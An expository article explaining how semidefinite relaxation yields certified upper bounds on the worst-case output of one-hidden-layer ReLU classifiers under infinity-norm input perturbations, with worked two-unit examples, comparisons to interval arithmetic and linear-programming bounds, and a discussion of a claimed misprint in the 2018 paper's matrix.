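# Semidefinite relaxation for bounding the output of one-hidden-layer ReLU networks under bounded input changes

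## The problem: the largest output a small change of input can cause

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest. Small changes to the input, often too small for a person to see, can change which class the network picks. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. Semidefinite relaxation is a method for proving that no adversarial example exists within a given distance of an input. It replaces the search for the worst possible change, which is intractable in general, with an easier problem whose answer may be too high but never too low. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) developed the method for networks with one hidden layer.

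### The network, the margin and the input box

A one-hidden-layer network takes $d$ numbers, the input $x$, and forms $m$ weighted sums of them. It replaces every negative sum with zero and adds up the results using a second set of weights:

$$f(x) = v^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0).$$

Each row of the matrix $W$ holds the weights of one sum, and $v$ holds the $m$ output weights. A hidden unit computes one of these sums and replaces it with zero if it is negative. The unit is active when its sum is positive. Papers also call this a two-layer network because it has two layers of weights. Trained networks usually add a constant, the bias, to each sum, but the formulas omit it for brevity.

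A classifier has one output per class, whereas $f$ has only one. Class $i$ has its own output weights $V_i$ and the score $V_i^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$. Subtracting the score of the right class $y$ from the score of a wrong class $i$ gives another one-hidden-layer network, with $v = V_i - V_y$. This difference is the margin. If it is above zero, the wrong class outscores the right one and the network misclassifies the input. (Some papers subtract the other way round, so that a positive margin means safe.) A classifier of handwritten digits has nine wrong classes for every image, so nine margins have to stay below zero.

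The attacker may move every coordinate of the input by at most $\epsilon$. The permitted inputs form the input box,

$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{\tilde x : |\tilde x_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i\},$$

which is the ball of radius $\epsilon$ in the infinity norm. Raghunathan and colleagues concede that "imperceptible" is hard to define formally, and they use the box because it is the common stand-in. They also assume that the attacker knows every weight. What one wants to know is the worst-case margin, $\max f(\tilde x)$ over all $\tilde x$ in the box.

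For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the box has 784 dimensions and $2^{784}$ corners. In any region where the set of active units stays the same, $f$ is linear and easy to maximize. But the number of such regions can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and a local search can get stuck at a local maximum. The general problem is NP-hard. Around 2018, exact solvers could need several hours for a single input, even on networks with a few hundred hidden units.

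### Two hidden units that cannot both be large

A network with two inputs and two hidden units already shows most of the difficulty. It comes from a second paper by the same three researchers, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad x = (0, 0).$$

Here $W$ has rows $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and $v = (1, 1)$. The outputs of the two hidden units are $z_1$ and $z_2$.

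For any two numbers $a$ and $b$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b)$ equals the largest of $0$, $a$, $b$ and $a + b$. So

$$f(x) = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2,\; x_1 - x_2,\; 2x_1).$$

Neither coordinate exceeds $\epsilon$ in size inside the box, so none of the four terms can exceed $2\epsilon$. The input $(\epsilon, 0)$ reaches $2\epsilon$, as does every other point in the box with $x_1 = \epsilon$, so the true maximum is $2\epsilon$.

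We can now bound each hidden unit separately. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ is at most $2\epsilon$, and so is $x_1 - x_2$, which gives $z_1 + z_2 \le 4\epsilon$. In any network, the sum in hidden unit $j$ can rise over the box by at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights in row $j$. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) ranks this kind of interval arithmetic, carried through the network one operation at a time, as requiring the least computation of the approximate verifiers.

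In the example, the bound from interval arithmetic is too large by a factor of two. The attacker can raise $z_1$ to $2\epsilon$ only by setting $x_2 = \epsilon$, which makes $z_2$ zero, and can raise $z_2$ to $2\epsilon$ only by setting $x_2 = -\epsilon$, which makes $z_1$ zero. The pairs $(z_1, z_2)$ that real inputs can produce fill the triangle $z_1, z_2 \ge 0$, $z_1 + z_2 \le 2\epsilon$. Interval arithmetic allows the whole square with side $2\epsilon$, including the corner $(2\epsilon, 2\epsilon)$, which no input can produce.

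### Attacks give lower bounds, certificates give upper bounds

An attack is any procedure that picks a point $\tilde x$ in the box. Since $f(\tilde x)$ cannot exceed the maximum, every attack yields a lower bound on the worst-case margin. If that bound is above zero, the attack has found an adversarial example. If it is below zero, a better attack may still succeed.

One attack, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, gives a poor lower bound in this example. It computes the gradient of $f$ at the starting input and moves each coordinate by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign. At $x = (0, 0)$ both sums are at the kink of the ReLU, where common software sets the slope to zero. The computed gradient is therefore zero, so the method leaves the input unchanged and gives a lower bound of $0$, while the true maximum is $2\epsilon$.

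Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger attack that takes many small steps, here from a random starting point in the box. It reaches $2\epsilon$ from starting points in three quarters of the box. In the remaining quarter, where $x_1 < -|x_2|$, both units are off and $f$ is flat, so the gradient is zero and an attack that starts there doesn't move.

A certificate is a proven upper bound on the worst-case margin. If it is below zero, no attack in the box can succeed, but a bound above zero is inconclusive because it may be too loose. Suppose a bias shifts the margin in the example to $f(x) - 3\epsilon$. The true worst case is then $-\epsilon$, so the input is safe, but bounding the units separately gives $4\epsilon - 3\epsilon = +\epsilon$, which is too loose to prove it.

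*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible errors for the same one-hidden-layer setting. There are no false positives, because an input that an attacker can break never receives a certificate. False negatives, which are robust inputs without a certificate, do occur, and no one can count them directly. However, the share of inputs that are robust is at least the share with a certificate and at most the share that survives the best known attack. On one set of digit images, these bounds were 36% and 48%, which left about one image in eight undecided.

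### What convex optimization supplies

Interval arithmetic is a crude form of relaxation, which bounds a maximum from above by taking the maximum over a larger set. The square contains the triangle, so the maximum over the square, $4\epsilon$, must be at least the maximum over the triangle, $2\epsilon$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that a relaxation used for certification may add activations that no input can produce, but must never exclude one that some input can.

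The larger set is useful only if maximizing over it is easier, so we look for a convex set. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Any local maximum of a linear function on a convex set is also the global maximum, so a method that keeps increasing the function can't get stuck at a lower value. The hard part is finding a convex set that is not much larger than the original. For the products of variables in the bound of Raghunathan and colleagues, a set of matrices is a good candidate.

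A symmetric matrix $X$ is positive semidefinite, written $X \succeq 0$, if $u^\top X u \ge 0$ for every vector $u$. Freund's *Introduction to Semidefinite Programming (SDP)* gives the equivalent condition that all eigenvalues of $X$ are nonnegative. A third equivalent condition, which is easier to picture, is that $X$ is a table of inner products, with $X_{ij} = p_i \cdot p_j$ for some vectors $p_1, \dots, p_n$. Any such matrix is positive semidefinite because $u^\top X u$ is the squared length of $\sum_i u_i p_i$. For the converse, MOSEK's *Semidefinite optimization* takes the eigenvalue decomposition $X = Q \Lambda Q^\top$ and uses the columns of $\Lambda^{1/2} Q^\top$ as the vectors, which works because nonnegative eigenvalues have real square roots.

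A 3-by-3 matrix with ones on the diagonal and the same number $c$ everywhere else has eigenvalues $1 + 2c$ and, twice, $1 - c$, so it is positive semidefinite exactly when $-\tfrac12 \le c \le 1$. In that case, its entries are the inner products of three unit vectors, and $c$ is the cosine of the angle between any two of them. Two unit vectors can point in opposite directions, giving $c = -1$, but three cannot all be opposite to one another. For three, the smallest possible $c$ is $-\tfrac12$, when they are 120 degrees apart. The condition $X \succeq 0$ restricts all the entries jointly, which interval arithmetic did not do with $z_1$ and $z_2$.

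A semidefinite program finds a matrix $X$ that maximizes a linear function of its entries, $\sum_{ij} C_{ij} X_{ij}$, subject to linear constraints on those entries and to $X \succeq 0$. (Minimizing is the same problem with the sign of $C$ reversed.) The feasible set is convex because a weighted average of two positive semidefinite matrices is positive semidefinite. Interior-point methods solve such programs with polynomial worst-case complexity (Vandenberghe and Boyd, *Semidefinite Programming*, 1996).

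Products of variables can be written as entries of a matrix. Suppose we want to choose three signs $a, b, c$, each $+1$ or $-1$, to maximize $-(ab + ac + bc)$. At least two of the signs must agree, so the maximum is $1$. If we put the signs into a vector $y = (a, b, c)$, the matrix $X = yy^\top$ contains their products, and the objective is linear in $X$. This matrix is positive semidefinite, has ones on its diagonal, and has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row.

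The rank condition is the one that spoils convexity. Drop it, and what remains is a semidefinite program over arrows of length one instead of signs. Its value follows from

$$0 \le \|p_1 + p_2 + p_3\|^2 = 3 + 2(X_{12} + X_{13} + X_{23}),$$

so the objective is at most $\tfrac32$, and three arrows 120 degrees apart reach it. The relaxation overshoots by half, because arrows in a plane have room that signs on a line do not. Sometimes there is no overshoot. If an optimal matrix happens to have rank one, as MOSEK points out, it also solves the original problem. A relaxation whose optimal value equals that of the original problem is called tight.

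### Where the method came from

By 2017 researchers had proposed many defences against adversarial examples, and other researchers had broken most of them. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's output probabilities, looked effective until Carlini and Wagner designed attacks that defeated it. Some researchers argued that realistic changes of viewpoint removed the danger, but others refuted this five days later.

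The best-known audit is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018). It examined nine defences accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR 2018, all of which claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven appeared strong because their gradients were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attack, which is a larger version of the problem in the flat quarter of the two-unit example. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one in part. The audit excluded two defences that came with proofs, including the semidefinite method. Maleki and colleagues still describe defences without certificates as often failing against attacks tailored to them.

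Raghunathan and colleagues also had a reason to distrust attacks as a training tool. Adversarial training fits the network to the inputs that an attack finds, so it minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss. This bound is misleadingly low for weights where the attack works badly, and training can drift towards those weights. Training that minimizes an upper bound instead tends to avoid weights where the bound is loose, because the bound overstates their worst-case loss. The bound has to be fast enough to compute repeatedly during training, which ruled out the exact solvers.

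Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, arrived independently at the same plan with a different relaxation. They first compute a lower and an upper limit for the sum inside each hidden unit. Then they replace the bent graph of the ReLU between those limits with the triangle that encloses it, which leaves a linear program. In the two-unit example each sum lies between $-2\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$, and the upper edges of the two triangles are

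$$z_1 \le \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2 + 2\epsilon), \qquad z_2 \le \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2 + 2\epsilon).$$

Adding them gives $z_1 + z_2 \le x_1 + 2\epsilon \le 3\epsilon$. This bound is tighter than $4\epsilon$ because both units must now use the same value of $x_2$. It is still larger than the true maximum because each triangle constrains one unit's output without taking the other's into account.

Wong and Kolter's linear program extends to deep and convolutional networks, unlike the semidefinite bound of January 2018. But their method needs a separate linear program for every input, while one semidefinite program per pair of classes covers all inputs. Neither bound is always tighter. On small networks, Wong and Kolter found that their method gave lower error under attack and the semidefinite method gave lower error on ordinary images, and they suggested combining the two.

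## Bounding the output by a quadratic expression

Interval arithmetic bounds each hidden unit and then adds up the results. Raghunathan and colleagues instead start from how fast the output can change as the input moves. They bound the increase $f(\tilde x) - f(x)$ and add that bound to $f(x)$, which takes one forward pass to compute.

### From the change in output to the steepest gradient

Draw the straight segment from $x$ to $\tilde x$ and let $r$ run from 0 to 1 along it. The total change in output is the sum of the small changes along the way:

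$$f(\tilde x) - f(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(x + r(\tilde x - x)\big)^\top (\tilde x - x)\, dr.$$

This equation is exact, at least for smooth $f$. The Fast Gradient Sign Method uses only the gradient at $x$, so it fails on the two-unit example, $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ at the origin. On the way from $(0,0)$ to $(\epsilon, 0)$, both units are active and the gradient is $(2, 0)$, so the integral gives the correct rise of $2\epsilon$. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the failure of several defences to the same reliance on the gradient at a single point. Those defences trained networks to have small gradients at the training inputs, but the resulting functions curved sharply near those inputs.

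Evaluating the integral for every $\tilde x$ is no easier than the original problem, so the next step replaces the gradient along the path with the worst gradient anywhere in the box. For a gradient $g$ and a displacement $\delta$ whose coordinates are at most $\epsilon$ in size,

$$g^\top \delta \;\le\; \sum_i |g_i|\,|\delta_i| \;\le\; \epsilon \sum_i |g_i| \;=\; \epsilon \|g\|_1 .$$

This is a case of Hölder's inequality, and the sum of absolute values is the $\ell_1$ norm. The box is convex, so the whole segment lies inside it, and therefore

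$$f(\tilde x) \;\le\; f(x) + \epsilon \max_{z \in B_\epsilon(x)} \|\nabla f(z)\|_1 .$$

For a linear classifier $f(x) = w^\top x$, the gradient is $w$ everywhere and the inequality is tight. The attacker reaches exactly $f(x) + \epsilon\|w\|_1$ by moving each coordinate by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of $w_i$. With a hidden layer, the gradient varies, and the bound replaces the integral's average gradient along one path with the steepest gradient anywhere in the box.

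Raghunathan and colleagues credit Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) with a bound of the same form. Hein and Andriushchenko computed it efficiently for input changes measured by Euclidean length, but the box requires different techniques.

The steepest gradient in a region is also called the local Lipschitz constant. This is the smallest $L$ such that, between any two points of the region, the output changes by at most $L$ times the largest change in any coordinate. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, proved that it equals the largest gradient norm in the region, even for functions with kinks, if the gradient is suitably defined there. A Lipschitz constant limits decreases as well as increases, so at $x = 0$ the network $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ gets the same bound $\epsilon$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, even though its output cannot increase.

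### Free slopes and a sign vector

With one hidden layer, the chain rule gives the gradient explicitly:

$$\nabla f(z) = W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, s, \qquad s_j = \mathrm{ReLU}'(W_j z).$$

Here $W_j$ is row $j$ of $W$, and $\mathrm{diag}(v)$ is the square matrix with $v$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The gradient is a weighted sum of the rows of $W$, in which row $j$ has weight $v_j s_j$. The slope $s_j$ is 1 if hidden unit $j$ is active at $z$ and 0 if it is not. The point $z$ appears nowhere else in the formula, so the gradient is linear in the slope vector $s$. (In deeper networks the slopes of different layers multiply each other.)

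Finding which slope vectors occur somewhere in the box is a combinatorial problem. Raghunathan and colleagues avoid it by letting $s$ be any vector in $[0,1]^m$, whether or not some input produces it. The bound remains valid, though they acknowledge that it may become looser. Because this step requires only that the slopes lie between 0 and 1, it also works for the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation function. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds $\tfrac14$, so the bound on the rise shrinks to a quarter of its ReLU value.

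The absolute values in the $\ell_1$ norm are still in the way. For any number $g_i$, the largest value of $t_i g_i$ with $t_i$ between $-1$ and $1$ is $|g_i|$, so $\|g\|_1 = \max_{t \in [-1,1]^d} t^\top g$. The vector $t$ is the sign vector. Substituting it gives the quadratic bound:

$$f(\tilde x) \;\le\; f(x) + \epsilon \max_{s,\,t}\; t^\top W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, s, \qquad 0 \le s_j \le 1,\;\; -1 \le t_i \le 1 .$$

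The expression expands to $\sum_i \sum_j t_i W_{ji} v_j s_j$. Each term is a fixed coefficient, $W_{ji} v_j$, times a product of two variables, $t_i s_j$. The entries of a positive semidefinite matrix can replace these products.

The quadratic expression limits how much the network's output can change. It isn't a formula for the output itself, which is piecewise linear in $\tilde x$, and it doesn't contain $\tilde x$. The $t$ that maximizes the expression need not be an attack, because moving the input to $x + \epsilon t$ may leave the output unchanged.

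In the two-unit example,

$$W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, s = (s_1 + s_2,\; s_1 - s_2), \qquad \|W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, s\|_1 = 2\max(s_1, s_2) \le 2 .$$

The quadratic bound is $2\epsilon$, which is the true maximum. Interval arithmetic gave $4\epsilon$, and Wong and Kolter's linear program gave $3\epsilon$. The improvement comes from adding the two units' gradients before taking absolute values. When both units are active, their weights on $x_2$ are $1$ and $-1$ and cancel, so changing $x_2$ does not affect the output.

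### The missing derivative at zero

ReLU has no derivative at zero, so $f$ can lack a gradient wherever some hidden sum is zero. Raghunathan and colleagues say only that their analysis holds as long as $f$ is differentiable almost everywhere, meaning everywhere outside a set of volume zero. This argument is incomplete because the integral runs along a segment, which has zero area in the plane, so the exceptional set can contain the entire segment. In the two-unit example, the sum $x_1 - x_2$ is zero at every point between $(0,0)$ and $(\epsilon,\epsilon)$, so $f$ has no gradient anywhere on the segment.

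The usual fix is to allow a set of slopes at the kink. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, use the Clarke gradient, which for ReLU is 0 below zero, 1 above zero and the whole interval $[0,1]$ at zero. For a function of several variables, the corresponding set is the generalized Jacobian, which contains the limits of gradients at differentiable points approaching the given one, and all weighted averages of those limits.

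Suppose we give the second unit an arbitrary slope $c$ in $[0,1]$ on the segment where its slope is undefined. The gradient becomes $(1 + c,\, 1 - c)$, and its dot product with the displacement $(\epsilon, \epsilon)$ is $2\epsilon$ for every $c$. The choice of $c$ makes no difference because $c$ multiplies the change in the unit's input, which is zero along the path.

Bolte and Pauwels (2019), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, developed the general theory of set-valued gradients that satisfy the chain rule at almost every point of any curve, whichever element of the set one picks. The gradients that the chain rule produces for ReLU networks have this property. Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, used this property to integrate along the segment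 between two inputs and prove that the largest norm of such a gradient bounds the change in output.

Chen and colleagues also explain why "almost everywhere" is not enough in general. The function $\max(y_1, y_2)$ with $y_1 = y_2 = x$ is $x$. If we assign $\max$ the gradient $(0,0)$ on the line $y_1 = y_2$, which has zero area, the chain rule gives a slope of 0 for every $x$ instead of 1. They accept that the simple argument works for ReLU networks, where each kink involves only one variable, but warn that it fails for other common components such as max pooling. More recently, Traoré (2026), in *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields*, proved the chain rule along curves for every continuous function assembled from finitely many smooth pieces. The proof covers gradients taken from whichever piece applies at a point, even if they lie outside the Clarke set.

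Software can return such a gradient. For example, Jordan and Dimakis write the function $x$ as $2x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. PyTorch sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, so it computes a derivative of 2 at $x = 0$, where the right answer is 1. This error would spoil an exact computation of the Lipschitz constant, but an upper bound remains valid because extra gradients can only raise a maximum. The upper bound only requires that no genuine gradient is missing, and Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, note that the free slopes include the entire generalized Jacobian.

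Wang and colleagues also point to an argument that needs no derivatives. When the sum in hidden unit $j$ moves from $a$ to $b$, its ReLU output moves in the same direction or stays put, and never moves further than the sum did. So $\mathrm{ReLU}(b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a) = s_j (b - a)$ for some $s_j$ in $[0,1]$. Write the displacement $\tilde x - x$ as $\epsilon t$, with $t$ in $[-1,1]^d$. The sum in unit $j$ then moves by $\epsilon W_j t$, and

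$$f(\tilde x) - f(x) = \epsilon \sum_j v_j s_j W_j t = \epsilon\, t^\top W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, s .$$

Every change in output that an attacker can cause therefore equals $\epsilon$ times the quadratic expression for some $s$ and $t$, so maximizing over both gives the quadratic bound. The looseness comes from treating $s$ and $t$ as independent in this maximization, when in the network the starting input and the displacement determine $s$ (except for units whose sum doesn't move, where $s_j$ has no effect).

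### Three networks where the bound is too high

Even networks with a single input can show how much this independence loosens the bound. These networks have biases, which don't change the derivation because a bias affects the gradient only through the slopes.

For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ at $x = 0$ with $\epsilon = 1$, moving the input to $1$ raises the output by $0.5$, because the function is flat until $x = 0.5$. The steepest gradient in the box is 1, so the bound is 1. The bound is loose because it uses the largest slope, which occurs on only half of the path, instead of the average slope.

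The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so raising the input by $\epsilon$ raises the output by exactly $\epsilon$. Its gradient is $s_1 + s_2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the slopes of the two ReLUs. The second term has a plus sign because the second unit's two weights are both negative. Away from zero, exactly one unit is active, so the gradient is 1. If the slopes can vary freely, both can equal 1, which gives a gradient of 2 and a bound of $2\epsilon$.

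For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ at $x = 0$ with $\epsilon = 1$, the hidden sum stays between $-11$ and $-9$, so the output is always 0. The gradient is zero throughout the box, so a bound based on the steepest gradient there would be exact. The quadratic bound on the rise, however, is 1, because the free slope can still equal 1.

The table compares these networks with the two-unit example. In all four cases $f(x) = 0$, so the largest rise is also the largest output.

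| Network, at $x = 0$ | True rise | $\epsilon$ × steepest gradient in the box | Quadratic bound | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$, $\epsilon = 1$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ | $2\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$, $\epsilon = 1$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ | $2\epsilon$ | $2\epsilon$ | $2\epsilon$ | $4\epsilon$ |

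Interval arithmetic, though the cruder method, is exact on all three one-input networks. It uses the starting value of each hidden sum, which the quadratic bound omits, but it doesn't require all units to share one displacement, as the quadratic bound does. Both methods give valid upper bounds, so one can compute both and keep the smaller.

On trained networks, free slopes can loosen the bound less than these examples suggest. Wang and colleagues call the largest gradient norm under free slopes the formal global Lipschitz constant, "formal" because it treats every pattern of active units as possible. For a digit classifier with 16 hidden units, they tried every pattern and got 175.24. The largest gradient norm at 200,000 random inputs was also 175.24, so a real input attains the maximum to two decimals. With 256 hidden units, there were too many patterns to try. A semidefinite upper bound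 gave 425.04 and sampling gave 306.98, so the free slopes and the semidefinite relaxation together overstate that network's steepest gradient by at most about 38%. These figures cover the whole input space, and the gradient around one particular image may be far smaller.

### One number for every input

The maximum $L = \max_{s,t} t^\top W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, s$ depends only on the weights, not on the biases or the input, so it can be computed once and used for every input and every $\epsilon$. The margin stays below zero throughout the box whenever $f(x) + \epsilon L < 0$. An input with a negative margin is therefore safe against this wrong class for every $\epsilon$ below $-f(x)/L$, and the smallest such ratio over all wrong classes gives a radius within which no attack can succeed.

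A classifier needs one $L$ for each pair of classes. Swapping the two classes turns $v$ into $-v$, but replacing $t$ with $-t$ undoes the change, so $L$ is the same in either order and ten classes need 45 values rather than 90. Raghunathan and colleagues took about ten minutes to compute the semidefinite upper bound on each one, or around eight hours per network. After that, certifying another image takes one run of the network and a few comparisons.

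However, the bound adds the same allowance for an attack at every input. At $(-3\epsilon, 0)$, both units of the two-unit example are off throughout the box, so the output cannot change, yet the bound still adds $2\epsilon$. Likewise, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ all have $L = 1$.

Restricting the slopes to those possible in the box can recover some of the loss. If a hidden sum cannot change sign there, its slope is fixed at 0 or 1. Shi and colleagues bound gradients in this way, but their method must be rerun for each input. The exact solver of Jordan and Dimakis averaged 69 seconds per box on digit networks with only 60 hidden units across three layers.

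Chen and colleagues measured the trade-off on the digit network that Raghunathan and colleagues trained, which has 784 inputs and 500 hidden units. For the score of one class, their upper bound on the steepest gradient was 14.56 globally and 12.70 within a box of radius 0.1. The local bound is 13% lower and took almost six hours to compute. Computing it for all 10,000 test images, one after another, would take more than six years for a single class.

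Chen and colleagues then tried a compromise, using a single box large enough to contain every image and tying each slope to the sign of its hidden sum. One set of computations again covered all images, and it certified 67.6% of them at $\epsilon = 0.1$, compared with 65% for the original method. They attribute the gain to their exact description of the ReLU's slope. But they also used a tighter and slower relaxation, so the free slopes may account for only part of this small difference.

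Computing $L$ exactly is hard, even though it is needed only once per pair of classes. The quadratic expression is linear in $s$ for fixed $t$ and linear in $t$ for fixed $s$, so it has a maximum where every $s_j$ is 0 or 1 and every $t_i$ is $-1$ or $1$. Once $s$ is fixed, the signs of the gradient give the best $t$, so $L$ can be found by trying all $2^m$ slope patterns. Wang and colleagues did this in about five seconds for 16 hidden units, but for 256 units the computation exceeded their limit of 20 hours. They also proved that computing $L$ is NP-hard, as is approximating it arbitrarily closely.

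Local search can stop below the maximum. In the two-unit example, the expression is $t_1(s_1 + s_2) + t_2(s_1 - s_2)$, and its maximum is 2. At $t = (-1, 0)$ and $s = (0, 0)$ it equals zero, and no small change of the variables increases it. A search that stops there yields only a lower bound on $L$.

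## Lifting the quadratic expression into a matrix, and setting its diagonal

Maximizing the quadratic expression over $s$ and $t$ is NP-hard, so the quadratic bound is not yet something one can compute for a real network. Raghunathan and colleagues relax it in the same way as the three-sign problem, by writing every product of two variables as an entry of a matrix. They follow Goemans and Williamson, who in 1995 used such a relaxation for MAXCUT, the problem of splitting the vertices of a graph into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. (The three-sign problem is MAXCUT for a triangle.)

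### Rescaling the slopes

In the three-sign problem every variable was $+1$ or $-1$, so every square was 1. The entries of the sign vector $t$ run from $-1$ to $1$ and fit this pattern, but the slopes run from 0 to 1. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore write the slope of hidden unit $j$ as $\tfrac12(1 + s_j)$ and let $s_j$ run from $-1$ to $1$. They keep the letter $s$ for the new variable. From here on, $s_j = 1$ means that unit $j$ has slope 1, and $s_j = -1$ means that it has slope 0. The problem becomes

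$$\max_{s,\,t}\; \tfrac12\, t^\top W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\,(\mathbf{1} + s), \qquad -1 \le s_j \le 1,\;\; -1 \le t_i \le 1,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of $m$ ones.

The rescaling makes the final bound smaller. The matrix program will limit each variable through its square, and a slope between $-1$ and $0$ also has a square of at most 1, so without the rescaling the program would allow negative slopes, which no ReLU has. For example, the ramp $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Its gradient is the difference of two slopes, which is at most 1 if both lie between 0 and 1 but could reach 2 if they could be negative.

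### One matrix for all the coefficients

Since $\mathrm{diag}(v)\mathbf{1} = v$, the objective multiplies out to

$$\tfrac12\big(t^\top W^\top v \;+\; t^\top W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, s\big).$$

The second term consists of products $t_i s_j$, while the first is linear in $t$. A linear term is also a product if one of its factors is the constant 1, so we stack everything into one vector $y = (1, t, s)$ with $1 + d + m$ entries. The coefficients go into a symmetric matrix whose rows and columns follow the same order:

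$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & v^\top W & 0 \\ W^\top v & 0 & W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v) \\ 0 & \mathrm{diag}(v) W & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

To check it, expand $y^\top M y$, which is the sum of $M_{ij} y_i y_j$ over all $i$ and $j$. Each product occurs twice, once above the diagonal of $M$ and once below:

$$y^\top M y = 2\, t^\top W^\top v + 2\, t^\top W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, s.$$

The objective is therefore $\tfrac14 y^\top M y$. One factor of $\tfrac12$ comes from rescaling the slopes, and the other is needed because $M$ is symmetric and counts each product twice. Wang and colleagues enter each coefficient only once, in a non-symmetric matrix, so their objective has the same value with $\tfrac12$ in front instead of $\tfrac14$.

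For the two-unit example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ at the origin, the order is $(1, t_1, t_2, s_1, s_2)$ and

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With both units active and $t = (1, 0)$, we have $y = (1, 1, 0, 1, 1)$ and $y^\top M y = 8$. A quarter of that is 2, the maximum found earlier.

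The diagonal of $M$ is zero because $y^\top M y$ has no squared terms. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, so those of $M$ add up to zero, and at least one is positive unless $M$ is zero. In the example, they are $\pm\sqrt6$, $\pm\sqrt2$ and $0$. Along the eigenvector of a positive eigenvalue, $y^\top M y$ curves upwards, so maximizing it is not a convex problem for any nonzero $M$.

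### A misprint in the 2018 paper

Equation (8) of *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* prints a different matrix:

$$M_{\text{printed}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & \mathbf{1}^\top W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v) \\ 0 & 0 & W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v) \\ \mathrm{diag}(v) W \mathbf{1} & \mathrm{diag}(v) W & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In this matrix, the linear term couples the constant 1 with $s$ instead of $t$. Expanding it as before gives

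$$\tfrac14\, y^\top M_{\text{printed}}\, y = \tfrac12\, (\mathbf{1} + t)^\top W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, s.$$

The ones are now added to the signs instead of the slopes, so the slopes range from $-1$ to $1$ and the signs from $0$ to $1$. These two ranges should be swapped.

The mistake can make the bound too low. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ outputs 0 at the origin, and moving the input to $(\epsilon, -\epsilon)$ raises the output to $2\epsilon$. The correct objective is $\tfrac12(t_1 - t_2)(1 + s)$, with a maximum of 2. In the printed version, the linear coefficient is the sum of the two weights, $1 - 1 = 0$, which leaves $\tfrac12(t_1 - t_2)s$, with a maximum of 1. The semidefinite relaxation does not change either maximum. The printed matrix therefore gives a bound of $\epsilon$, half of what an attacker can achieve, so a certificate based on it would be invalid. For the ramp,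 the printed matrix makes the bound too high, giving $2\epsilon$ instead of $\epsilon$.

Code with the misprinted matrix would still pass a test on the two-unit example. The example's matrix $W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)$ is symmetric, so swapping $t$ and $s$ does not change the maximum.

Equation (7) of the paper, just before the matrix, is correct, so the error seems to have been made in writing out $M$, not in the derivation. The conference version has the same misprint. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues compare their program with the 2018 one and put the linear term next to $t$ without mentioning the difference. Anyone implementing the certificate can avoid the error by building $M$ from equation (7).

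### Replacing products with matrix entries

The matrix $yy^\top$ contains all products $y_i y_j$, and the objective depends on $y$ only through them:

$$y^\top M y = \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\, y_i y_j = \mathrm{trace}(M\, yy^\top).$$

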